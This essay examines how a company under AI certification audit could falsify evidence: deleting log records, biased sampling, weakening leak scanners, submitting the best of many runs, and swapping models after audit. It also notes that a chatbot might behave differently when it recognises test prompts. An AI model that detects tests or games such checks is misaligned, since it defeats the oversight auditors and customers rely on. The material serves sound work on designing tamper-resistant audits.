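# Protecting Evidence from the Audited Party in Third-Party AI Certification

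## Why AI certificates depend on evidence the audited company produces

A certificate for an AI system is a public statement, by a body that did not build the system, that the system meets a published set of requirements. Customers and authorities trust it more than the developer's own word because the developer has an interest in a favourable answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, points out that self-assessment has a mixed record in many other industries. But outside bodies rarely make every measurement themselves. They rely largely on logs, test results and counts that the company's own machines generate, so a company that can alter this evidence can change the certification decision.

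*Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) divides certification among three parties. The auditee is the company whose system is up for certification. It decides which quality requirements the system has to meet, and how and how often to measure each one. It also writes the measurement code, which turns raw material such as logs, datasets and model files into numbers. The auditor, an outside party, decides whether the auditee's choices and set-up are suitable, then whether the evidence stays within the agreed limits, and reports its findings. The certification body sets the rules for the audit and issues or revokes the certificate based on the auditor's report. In routine operation, only the auditee handles the system, while the auditor reads the evidence and the certification body reads the report.

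A company might use a customer-service chatbot trained partly on customers' letters. To keep its certificate, the company must hold the leak rate, the share of test prompts that make the chatbot reveal someone's personal data, at or below 0.5%. The company runs 20,000 test prompts, and a program searches the answers for personal data such as addresses and account numbers. The chatbot passes if there are 80 leaks (0.4%) and fails if there are 120 (0.6%).

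The auditor's part in this can be very small. In Knoblauch and Großmann's example about the accuracy of customer records, the auditee's software counts the faulty records and sends the auditor that count, the total and the raw logs. The auditor divides the count by the total and compares the result with a limit, in this case 95% correct. The auditor does the arithmetic independently, but with figures the auditee supplied. If the chatbot company deleted 40 of its 120 leaks from the log before the count, the auditor would divide correctly but get 0.4% because the figures were wrong. Knoblauch and Großmann concede that evidence from the auditee's premises deserves less trust because the auditee can change it.

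### Why the measuring stays on the company's premises

Companies closely guard a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, because anyone with a copy can run the model. This is one obstacle to the simplest remedy, which would be to send the auditor everything and let it do the measuring. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of what an auditor needs to see is legitimately confidential. They recommend controlled forms of access, such as showing certain material to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

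Personal data raises a different problem. The leak test must compare the chatbot's output with customers' actual records to tell a real leak from an address the chatbot invented. Sending those records to an outside firm would disclose the data the certificate is meant to protect.

The logs are also very large. A service that handles ten million requests a day and logs four kilobytes for each writes 40 gigabytes a day, while calculating the leak rate takes only two whole numbers. Sending a small program to the logs transfers far less data than sending the logs to the program. Stored logs cannot settle every question, because some properties, such as how a model handles faulty input, may show up only in a dedicated test.

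Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and Brundage and colleagues grade this on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the first level and judged the third and fourth not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Audits of the leading AI companies at that time therefore didn't give auditors enough protection against a dishonest company.

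### From yearly visits to continuous evidence

Auditors have traditionally visited every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a project page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute where Knoblauch and Großmann work. That schedule suits a product that stays the same between visits. Machine-learning teams now commonly use MLOps, a set of practices that automates the retraining, testing and release of models, and every release can change how the system behaves. A chatbot that leaked on 0.4% of prompts in March might leak on 0.7% after retraining in April and keep its certificate until the next visit. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

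One solution is to stop changing the model. Knoblauch and Großmann cite a process that Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen described in 2021 for a medical product. The developers pick the best model, lock it, and have the whole product verified in that state. However, a better model then has to wait for the next round of verification.

The other way is to automate the audit along with the updates. In Knoblauch and Großmann's scheme, continuous auditing-based certification (CABC), software on the auditee's side extracts the evidence after each development cycle and sends it through a fixed interface, the audit API. The auditor's software checks the evidence against the limits, and the certification body renews or revokes the certificate based on the result. ETSI (2026), a European standards organisation, has since published a specification for a form of the scheme called continuous auditing-based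 conformity assessment (CABCA).

Automation makes the evidence more current but removes people from the scene. A visiting auditor can choose a machine, ask for a second run and watch it happen. When software reports after every cycle, no outsider is present, and Knoblauch and Großmann accept that technical means must now supply most of the trust that people and organisations used to provide. Frequent reporting can't replace that trust, because a company that has altered its leak counter once will send a false figure in every later report, even if each report arrives on time and in the right format.

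### The demand for outside audits

Until recently, independent audits were voluntary for AI developers. The clearest change is in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first US state law to require independent safety audits of developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California and New York require these developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but don't require an outside audit of either.

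The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to retain an independent auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and their group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls.

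The Act requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to review them on company premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. An auditor could therefore read a log on the company's own machine but have no copy to compare with the company's version a year later.

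TechNet, an industry group, opposed the audit requirement. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports the group's complaint that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. This is a fair objection to auditing against a loosely worded safety framework. It is weaker when the audit checks a fixed limit such as 0.5%, though the auditor still has to know whether the count is genuine.

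At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor and a board committee. The law firm also notes that the Accord leaves legislation for later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

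In the European Union the AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, a procedure to establish that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Those duties are not yet in force. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note of 20 November, gives the current dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
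| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards and of national frameworks for carrying out the assessments. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are published. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

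A conformity assessment need not involve an outsider. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. For products, the Digital Omnibus makes clear that including high-risk AI does not automatically require assessment by a notified body, the EU's term for an officially designated outside assessor. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where existing product law allows it. European law will therefore require assessment of many systems well before it requires independent evidence about them.

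Like Illinois, other jurisdictions have passed laws on independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and that Vietnam requires audits and independent testing for high-risk AI. Crowell & Moring report that California passed laws in the autumn of 2026 to set up a validation process for AI auditors.

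### Tools for protecting evidence

Five technical tools recur in proposals to keep an auditee from tampering with a measurement. The most basic is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A standard formula called SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a terabyte of logs, into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the "h" changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so an auditor who has kept those 64 characters can later check whether even a huge leak log has changed. A match proves only that the file has not changed since somebody took the hash, so a log that was false from the start will still match.

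A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer creates signatures with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. Suppose the auditor reviews the program that counts leaks and signs the program's hash. The company can read and run the program, but editing even one line changes the hash, and the company cannot produce the auditor's signature for the new hash. This assumes that attackers cannot break the underlying mathematics. In December 2026, the White House repeated its assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported.

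A software container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. The leak count may depend on the version of a text-matching library, or on the list of patterns that count as personal data. A container can include both, and a single hash can cover everything in it. But a container offers little protection against the owner of the machine, who can look inside it and change the program's memory while it runs.

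An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to close that gap. The processor sets aside part of the computer's memory, encrypts it, and blocks access by all other software, including the operating system, and by anyone with an administrator's password. The leak counter could then run on the company's own server, and if the hardware works as designed, the company's staff could not read its memory or change its code.

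An auditor working remotely, though, cannot see whether the counter is really running in an enclave. Remote attestation lets the auditor check this. The processor signs a statement containing the hash of the code in the enclave, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor first sends a fresh random number, which the statement must include so that the company cannot replay an old statement. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the leak counter it reviewed. If the hashes differ, another program produced the figure and the auditor can reject it.

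"Tamper-proof" is too loose a term for these tools, which make records either tamper-evident or tamper-resistant. A record is tamper-evident if altering it leaves a trace that a checker can find, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. It is tamper-resistant if something prevents the alteration, as a safe does. Hashes and signatures make a record tamper-evident. The company can still edit the leak counter, but the auditor can detect the change by comparing fingerprints. Enclaves are meant to make records tamper-resistant. Knoblauch and Großmann credit a digital fingerprint with tamper resistance, but a fingerprint can only reveal a change. That may be enough for a certificate, because the certification body can revoke it once the auditor reports a mismatch. However, this requires someone to take the fingerprint before the company makes its change, and someone to make the comparison afterward.

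## Listing the ways an auditee can alter a measurement

Choosing the right files to fingerprint requires knowing where a company could change its figure. The 0.5% limit for the chatbot comes from a worked example in ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the specification for CABCA. In the example, a fictional firm, ACME, has an AI assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for human staff. The risk is that a name, email address or phone number turns up in a summary or a system log. ACME checks the assistant's everyday work instead of its answers to test prompts, but calculates the leak rate the same way.

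### From the logs to the certificate

The assistant writes production logs, and some of its outputs go into a folder of samples. A scanner reads both, using pattern matching to find email addresses and phone numbers and a language model to find names. The scanner runs every week and whenever ACME deploys a new version. Its result goes into an evidence file, which the report draws on. ETSI's sample report covers July 2025 and gives a rate of 0.3%, a limit of 0.5% and the verdict "pass". A certification body can then issue or renew a certificate based on the report.

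ACME's own staff run the software and hold the files at every link before the last, which gives them at least eight places to intervene:

| Link | What the auditee could do | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threshold | Leave out a log, define personal data narrowly, raise the limit | The written specification |
| Choice of sample | Pick outputs with few leaks | A difference between the sample and the full set |
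| Log contents | Delete or edit leaking records, or never log them | Gaps in the numbering, or a mismatch with a copy held elsewhere |
| Scanner code or settings | Remove patterns, make the name detector less sensitive | A changed hash |
| Result | Overwrite the figure | A different figure when someone reruns the scanner |
| Report | Change the verdict, the dates or the version number | A mismatch with the evidence file |
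| Submission | Send it late, skip it, or send only the best of several runs | A gap in the schedule, or extra runs in the company's job records |
| Model | Replace it after the check | A changed hash, or an entry in the deployment records |

A trace is useful only if an outsider can access it and has something to compare it with. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0. Logs that the agent cannot change but its provider can, like ACME's, get 1. A record gets 2 if nobody can alter it unnoticed once its hash is public, and 3 if the company could not have fabricated it even before that. Most of the traces in the table start at grade 1, because the job records, deployment records and log numbering are also on ACME's machines.

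### Decisions made before the measurement

The easiest way for an auditee to pass is to set a more lenient limit. In ETSI's example, a limit of zero would be ideal but impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and ACME's engineers documented 0.5% as an acceptable risk. Suppose ACME's assistant produces 20,000 records and 180 of them contain personal data. (These figures, and the calculations that follow from them, are illustrative.) The leak rate of 0.9% fails under the 0.5% limit but would pass under a limit of 1%. The specification requires a justification for any such limit, but the company writes that justification itself.

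Narrowing the definition of personal data also lowers the rate. If half of the 180 leaks are names, and ACME decides that only email addresses and phone numbers count, the rate falls to 0.45%. ACME could also enlarge the total. The metric in the example is the share of "outputs/log entries" with personal data, so adding 16,000 routine entries, such as login times, would lower the rate to 0.5% (180 of 36,000).

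The measurement period also affects the result. ACME's requirement calls for a weekly check, while the sample report covers a month. If the assistant leaked on 0.9% of records in one week and 0.1% in each of the other three, and the weeks were equally busy, the monthly rate would be 0.3%. This matches the figure in ETSI's report, even though one week's rate was almost twice the limit.

An auditor can read all these choices in the specification, but not the alternatives the company tried first. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this problem for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. A provider can select flattering explanations by one criterion, then disclose a different, respectable criterion that fits them equally well. The auditor can confirm that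 the explanations match the disclosed criterion, but not that the provider considered no others. Similarly, ACME could try five definitions of personal data on last month's logs and write down the one that passes.

### Missing records

Deleting about one record in every 250 can turn a fail into a pass. If ACME removes 81 of the 180 leaking records, 99 remain among 19,919, a rate of 0.497%. Removing 80 would leave a rate of 0.502%, so 81 is the minimum. A more careful employee would instead blank out the personal data in 80 of the leaking records. The rate would then be exactly 0.5%, and because the total would still be 20,000, nobody could find the change by counting records.

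*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) proves a similar result for fairness audits, in which an auditor queries a model and compares how often it decides in favour of two groups. To pass, a dishonest provider must change at least as many answers as the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups and a gap one percentage point over the limit, the minimum is two answers. The same calculation gives the 80 edits to ACME's log, where the excess was 0.4 percentage points on 20,000 records. A larger audit requires more edits, but a script can make them with no extra difficulty.

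Deleted records may leave gaps in a numbered log, and the human agent's sent mail still contains the reply with the stranger's phone number. But if ACME switches off logging for certain tickets, the log will have no gap, and only records outside it could reveal the leak.

A company can also clean up whatever it expects an inspector to look at. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads it found. This would have made the regulators' search results look clean without the expense of systematically verifying ads.

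### Samples that look representative

A company can hand over a carefully chosen part of the log without altering it. ETSI's example includes a folder of sampled outputs among the scanner's inputs but sets no rule for drawing the sample. Research on biased samples, mainly from fairness audits, shows that a dishonest selection can be very hard to detect.

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) introduced the original method. Its algorithm looks for the sample that has the decision rates the auditee wants and otherwise stays as close as possible to the full data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of records into the other. For a few thousand records, the search takes seconds. A cruder method would sort the records by group and decision, then take as many of each kind as needed to make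 the two groups' rates equal. The resulting sample may have an odd mix of ages or postcodes, which could reveal the manipulation.

The first experiment used a simulated lender with 1,000 applicants, whose approval rates for two groups differed by 20 percentage points. The algorithm picked 200 applicants among whom the difference was below 10 points. A checker then compared the incomes in this sample with those of 200 other applicants, using a standard statistical test that wrongly flags an honest sample 5% of the time. Over 100 repetitions, at the setting most favourable to the cheat, the test flagged about 5% of the doctored samples, no more than it would have flagged if the lender had been honest. The method also worked on real data about US defendants' predicted risk of reoffending, where the algorithm chose 2,000 of 4,000 records.

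The checker in the lending experiment did not know the lender's decisions on its 200 comparison applicants. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the checking side much more information. The auditor sees only the company's sample, but a supervisory authority can obtain the full dataset and apply seven statistical tests to check whether the company drew the sample honestly. The paper measures fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the favourable-decision rate of the worse-treated group divided by that of the better-treated group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and regulators often require at least 0.8.

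Lafargue and colleagues started with seven datasets that all failed this standard. They used several methods to shift the data towards fairness, drew 100 samples from each shifted version, and kept the highest ratio that got past all seven tests. The best results across all methods were:

| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
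| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The cheat reached 0.8 on three of the seven datasets. Two of these, income and travel time, started not far below the limit. Larger samples helped the authority in every case. Lafargue and colleagues recommend using them and not letting the company choose the sample freely. They assume the company knows which tests the authority will run, so these results are close to a worst case.

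The bank-fraud dataset is the most relevant to leaks. Its true ratio was among the worst, yet a 10% sample could show perfect equality. Lafargue and colleagues explain that the outcome occurs in only about 1% of records, so changing a few of them is enough. Leaks are just as rare. Removing 81 of 20,000 records can shift the distribution of any characteristic, such as ticket length or time of day, by at most 0.4 percentage points. When comparing two sets of 20,000 records, the test that Fukuchi and colleagues used on the lender detects only differences of about 1.4 points or more. An authority with ACME's complete log could scan all of it and find the 0.9%, but an auditor with only the sample would have little chance of noticing anything odd.

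### A scanner that misses leaks

The count can be wrong even when the log is complete. If the scanner misses 45% of the 180 leaks, it finds 99 and reports a rate of 99 in 20,000, or 0.495%. This is almost the same as the rate after the 81 deletions.

Someone could get this result in several ways. The name detector may have a confidence threshold for counting a word as a name, and raising it slightly would make the detector miss more names. Deleting one line from the list of patterns could make the scanner miss all phone numbers written with a foreign country code. A program that runs before the scanner could also mask addresses in the scanner's copy of the logs while leaving customers' data exposed in the originals. This would not change the scanner's own code or settings, so a hash of the scanner alone would still match.

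The reported rate is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know the scanner's miss rate. ETSI's figure of 0.3% passes comfortably only if the scanner finds most leaks. Ignoring false alarms, a miss rate of 40% would put the true rate at exactly 0.5%, and a miss rate of 45% would put it at about 0.55%, which would fail. ACME's engineers combined two detection methods to improve coverage, but the example does not give their combined miss rate. The specification does require companies to document known sources of uncertainty, including any AI in the measuring tool, which would cover the name detector.

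### After the count

Overwriting the result takes the least skill, since someone only has to open the evidence file and change 0.9 to 0.3. It is also easy to expose while the inputs exist, because anyone can run the same scanner on the same logs and compare the results. ACME keeps its evidence for 180 days. After that, if the logs have also been deleted, nobody can repeat the count. An auditor who receives only hashes of the logs, which Knoblauch and Großmann allow as an alternative to the raw data, can't repeat it even at the start, because leaks can't be counted from a hash.

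A false report is easier still to catch if the auditor also has the evidence file, since a "pass" next to a rate of 0.9% is an obvious contradiction. Customers who see only the report can't make that comparison. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary on a security certification dispute, describes a whistleblower's allegations that the compliance start-up Delve produced fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes aspects of the allegations. The commentary sensibly advises companies to be curious when such reports show zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations, but a forger could avoid this suspicion by including a few incidents.

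The company can also run an assessment more often than required and report only a run that passes. Under Knoblauch and Großmann's scheme, the certification body keeps a machine-readable log of how often each assessment is due, which would expose a late or missing submission but not an extra run. Suppose ACME draws 2,000 of its 20,000 records at random and scans them. Even with a true rate of 0.9%, about one sample in 40 would pass by chance. If ACME draws 30 samples, it has a slightly better than even chance that at least one passes. It can then submit that one on time, with an unaltered log and a genuine scanner, and only ACME's own job records would show the other 29.

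### A different system in service

An auditee can make even a perfect measurement useless by giving customers a different model from the one measured. ETSI's sample report lists the system as "TicketClassifier v1.4", but ACME could retrain the model the next day and keep that label. The specification calls for a new check at every deployment, but the check starts only if ACME's software registers the change as a deployment.

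The company can alter how its system behaves without touching the model, by changing the standing instructions the model receives, the filters on its output, or the sources and tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Loosening ACME's output filter could double the leak rate, and a hash of the model's weights would still match. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss riskier ones, such as a version customised for one client. The finding would be true of the system examined, but readers might assume it covers the others.

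In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how far a company could widen the gap between two groups by switching models after a fairness audit. The auditor checks a model's decisions on a limited number of records. The company then deploys a different model that makes the same decisions on those records and whatever decisions the company chooses on the rest. Verma and colleagues prove that the company can widen the gap by at least (N − B) / s, where N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, B is the number of records the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group.

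For two groups of 5,000 people with an initial gap of 10 percentage points, N is 4,500. The company can widen the gap by 70 points if the auditor checks 1,000 records, and can still double it to 20 points if the auditor checks 4,000. These figures apply to a model flexible enough to memorise any pattern of decisions. In experiments with ordinary models, the manipulation stayed below the theoretical level, and larger audits reduced it further without eliminating it.

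Comparing file hashes can reveal that an auditee has switched models, but not that a single model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Lafargue and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected test conditions and temporarily produced compliant results. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing hashes would not have exposed the cheating. A leak test with 20,000 special prompts is vulnerable in the same way if the chatbot can tell the prompts from customers' letters. ACME's check is less vulnerable because it draws on ordinary work, but it depends more heavily on logs that have not been falsified.

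### Fraud and convenient error

Every alteration in the table can also happen by accident. A log system that runs out of disk space may drop 81 records, and a programmer in Berlin may forget that customers abroad write their phone numbers differently. The auditor receives the same 99 leaks whether or not the change was deliberate, and the certificate is equally wrong. Godinot and colleagues likewise note that providers who know about an audit can manipulate it "intentionally or inadvertently". They also cite cases in which errors in data that companies shared with researchers undermined published studies.

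Errors of this kind may not cancel out over time, because a company has more reason to look for the ones that hurt its results. A bug that raises ACME's leak rate to 0.9% threatens the certificate, so engineers will investigate it. If another bug lowers the rate to 0.3%, ACME passes and nobody has a reason to check the code. A company that fixes only the bugs that hurt it can end up with a scanner that understates its leak rate, even if nobody decided to cheat.

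Some errors remain even when the record is fully protected against tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that a verification provider recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have captured only part of the page. In 74 of the 82, the recording stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit. A hash of such a recording would be correct and a signature on it valid, but both would cover only the beginning of the page. If ACME's logger cut off long replies in the same way, the scanner would miss a phone number in the last paragraph.

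Whether a company committed fraud or made an error still affects how the certification body responds. The body may give the company a month to repair its scanner if it forgot a pattern, but revoke its certificate if it removed the pattern on purpose. To tell the two apart, the body needs to know who changed the scanner and when. A hash taken at the auditor's review can show that the pattern disappeared afterwards, but not who removed it.

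## Dividing the work between auditee, auditor and certification body

ACME's staff control almost every step between the logs and the certificate. Knoblauch and Großmann propose dividing that control by splitting the software into four layers with different owners. They write that the layering "promotes technical encapsulation to prevent tampering". Encapsulation means putting code behind a fixed interface, so that other parts of the system can use it but cannot change how it works. Whether this prevents tampering depends largely on who owns the machines that run the code.

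### The four layers

| Layer | Run by | Work | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Certification body | Keeps a registry, issues and revokes certificates | Certificate status, to the public |
| Audit | Auditor | Approves the set-up, then compares evidence with the limits | Audit report, to the certification body |
| Audit API | Auditor, who provides the receiving end | Defines the values each measurement needs and accepts them | Values with raw data or hashes, to the audit layer |
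| Machine-learning pipeline | Auditee | Trains and runs the system, extracts values from its artifacts | Values with raw data or hashes, to the audit API |

The certification layer is mainly a registry where customers can look up what a certificate covers and whether it is still valid. Before automated assessment begins, the auditor verifies the auditee's scope (the list of requirements and how often to check each one), and the auditee then submits it to the registry. In routine operation, the certification body receives only the audit report, so it depends on the auditor for everything it knows about the logs and the code.

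In the audit layer, human reviewers approve the set-up. Software then compares each delivery of evidence with the limits and writes the report. If the auditee changes the scope or the code, the reviewers must approve the set-up again.

The audit API is a web address to which the auditee's software sends named values, such as a count of faulty records. It lets one auditor work with companies whose pipelines have little in common. The idea came from cloud security. *Reducing Implementation Efforts in Continuous Auditing Certification Via an Audit API* (Knoblauch and Banse, 2019) described continuous auditing as tedious and unstandardised. Each service provider had to build the whole audit process itself. The paper proposed the interface to save providers this work, using a standard method with ready-made reference tools.

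Most of the measuring happens in the bottom layer. For each type of artifact, the auditee needs an extractor, a program that reads a log or model file and pulls out the relevant values. Some values are already in a log, but others require testing the model. Knoblauch and Großmann want these tests to run in a sealed environment on the auditee's premises. Another piece of code matches the extracted values to the fields of the audit API.

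### What two counts can tell an auditor

In Knoblauch and Großmann's customer-records example, at least 95% of the records must be correct, and the auditor receives two counts and the raw logs. The counts depend on warnings that the pipeline's loading program writes about any records that lack information. The auditee's software subtracts the number of warnings from the total number of records.

Dividing the work rules out some of the simplest frauds. Suppose 8,000 of 100,000 records trigger a warning. The auditor calculates that 92% of records have no warning and reports a failure. The auditee cannot turn this into a pass by editing the verdict or quietly lowering the threshold to 90%, because the comparison takes place on the auditor's computer.

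The auditee could still submit 95,000 as the number of correct records. An auditor who only divides the submitted counts would accept it, but one who also counts the warnings in the raw logs would find 8,000 instead of 5,000. Recounting takes little effort and is the best reason to send the logs as well as the counts. Recounting won't reveal the discrepancy if someone deletes 3,000 warnings before submitting the logs.

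The company might not need to delete anything. A programmer could make the loader fill empty telephone fields with the word "unknown", which would stop 3,000 of the warnings. The log would be authentic, both counts would match it, and the auditor would correctly calculate 95%. Yet 8,000 records would still lack information. To catch this, the auditor would have to review the loader as well as the code that counts its warnings, although the company would need the loader even without an audit.

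### Tidy design and security boundaries

Software engineers use encapsulation mainly to keep large programs manageable. If ACME's leak scanner sits behind a fixed interface, ACME can improve its name detector without asking the auditor to rewrite anything. A programmer working on the chatbot is also less likely to break the leak count by accident. Both benefits depend on everyone using the interface.

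A scanner running on ACME's server is not a security boundary, because the server's administrator can bypass it. The administrator can edit the scanner's file, replace a library it uses or change its memory while it runs. The administrator can also leave the scanner alone and send the audit API a false leak rate, such as 0.3%, by hand. The API can check that the message has a number in the right field, but a false number would pass that check. Requiring a password or a digital signature from ACME would keep out strangers, but not ACME's own staff, who have the password and the signing key.

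You can tell the two kinds of boundary apart by checking who has administrator rights on each side. ACME has none on the auditor's server, so that boundary protects the auditor's calculation from ACME. Inside ACME, the same people may administer both the scanner and the system it measures, so an interface between the two is good design but offers almost no security against the company.

With layering alone, Knoblauch and Großmann's claim about tampering therefore holds for the verdict but not for the measurement. But they add a fingerprint of the approved set-up and suggest containers and enclaves. They also suggest that the auditor and certification body could supply a sealed environment to run their own layers on the auditee's premises. If that seal failed, the auditee could tamper with the verdict too, and would be better placed to cheat than if the auditor had kept its software on its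 own premises.

### Who should write the measurement code

Knoblauch and Großmann have the auditee write the measurement code and the auditor review it. The auditee knows what its logs mean and which tools produced them. Measurements also differ from system to system. For example, checking the format of a table means looking for missing values, while checking a set of images may mean looking at their resolution or labels. The weakness is that the auditee benefits from a good result. The auditor has to notice what the code leaves out, such as a pattern for foreign telephone numbers, which is harder than spotting a faulty line.

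The auditor could write the code instead. Knoblauch and Großmann allow for this, mentioning that an auditor might carry out the whole set-up at the auditee's site. Knoblauch, in the cloud services white paper *Continuous auditing certification*, expects more assurance if a third party supports or performs the preparation. An outside author has less reason to make the scanner lenient. However, the auditor would have to learn each client's systems, which takes time and access to confidential material. It would also be judging its own work, and might be slow to find faults in a scanner it had written.

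A shared open tool would spare both sides some of this work. Clouditor, a tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, sends a cloud service controlled inputs and compares the responses with the expected ones. *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project, in which the institute is also a partner, that is building open-source tools and a common library of security metrics for certification. One metric checks which version of an encryption protocol a service uses. The recommended minimum is version 1.2, and the check can run every five minutes.

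When many companies use the same code, a correction made for one helps them all, and an unusual local version stands out. Shared code works best for standard checks, such as which encryption version a company uses. The leak rate depends on the languages customers write in and on how each company stores its logs, so someone would still have to write an adapter to feed each company's logs to a shared scanner. Companies could also study the public code to learn which leaks it misses. Companies using the same tool can still be held to different standards, because Banse and colleagues let each service set its own target values.

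The most promising arrangement combines these options. The auditee writes a short adapter for a shared scanner, and the auditor reviews the adapter and the settings. This leaves the auditor with much less untrusted code to read. But in ACME's case, the scanner still runs on ACME's own server, no matter who writes it.

### What the 2026 specification settled

The European standard grew out of this design. Knoblauch and Großmann's slides *Continuous Auditing Based Certification for ML-enabled Systems*, presented to ETSI in 2022, list a "trustworthy execution environment" among the requirements for implementing the scheme and propose that ETSI work on a common audit API. Großmann now chairs ETSI's working group on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. ETSI's January 2026 specification keeps the division of roles and the automated cycle but does not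 require enclaves or sealed code.

As in the 2023 design, the auditee chooses the measurements and carries them out. It must also maintain the measuring infrastructure and ensure the necessary artifacts exist. The auditor assesses the evidence the auditee provides and, where applicable, verifies or formally accepts the scope and metrics. ETSI also permits self-assessment, in which one company fills both roles. A certification body can start from either a self-assessment or a third-party assessment, but it must still examine both the report and the evidence.

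In the 2023 design, the auditor compares the counts with the limit. The ETSI specification shifts this task toward the auditee, who oversees software that runs the checks and generates the assessment results. ACME's sample report already contains the words "pass" and "conformant" when it reaches the outside auditor, who then makes its own determination. Little changes if the auditor repeats the comparison from the underlying evidence, but if it only reads the report, the auditee has computed the verdict and the main protection of separating the roles is lost.

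The audit API, a secure interface that gives outside auditors access to a provider's results, is now optional. A provider can offer it if it wants a fully automated assessment. For certificates that update automatically, ETSI makes the provider "liable for the continuous provision and integrity of the evidence". The certification body is responsible for carrying out the automated assessment and decision correctly and impartially. A technical specification cannot create a right to damages by itself, so the legal force of this rule will depend on contracts, certification schemes and national law.

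ETSI requires the auditee to encrypt stored results, restrict access to authorised personnel, keep artifacts under version control, and use integrity checks to help establish the data's history. These measures help against an intruder, but the authorised personnel may include employees with a reason to change the figures. ETSI also does not specify who must hold the reference values for the integrity checks. If ACME holds both a file and its reference hash, it can replace them together.

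Responsibility can also be split among several companies. ACME might buy its language model from a supplier that runs its own assessments. The specification lets ACME's assessment query the supplier's results automatically and include them, so that each company vouches for its own part. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance". ACME then doesn't have to measure a model it may not be able to inspect, but its auditor may rely on evidence from a company the auditor has never visited.

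#### The case for leaving protection open

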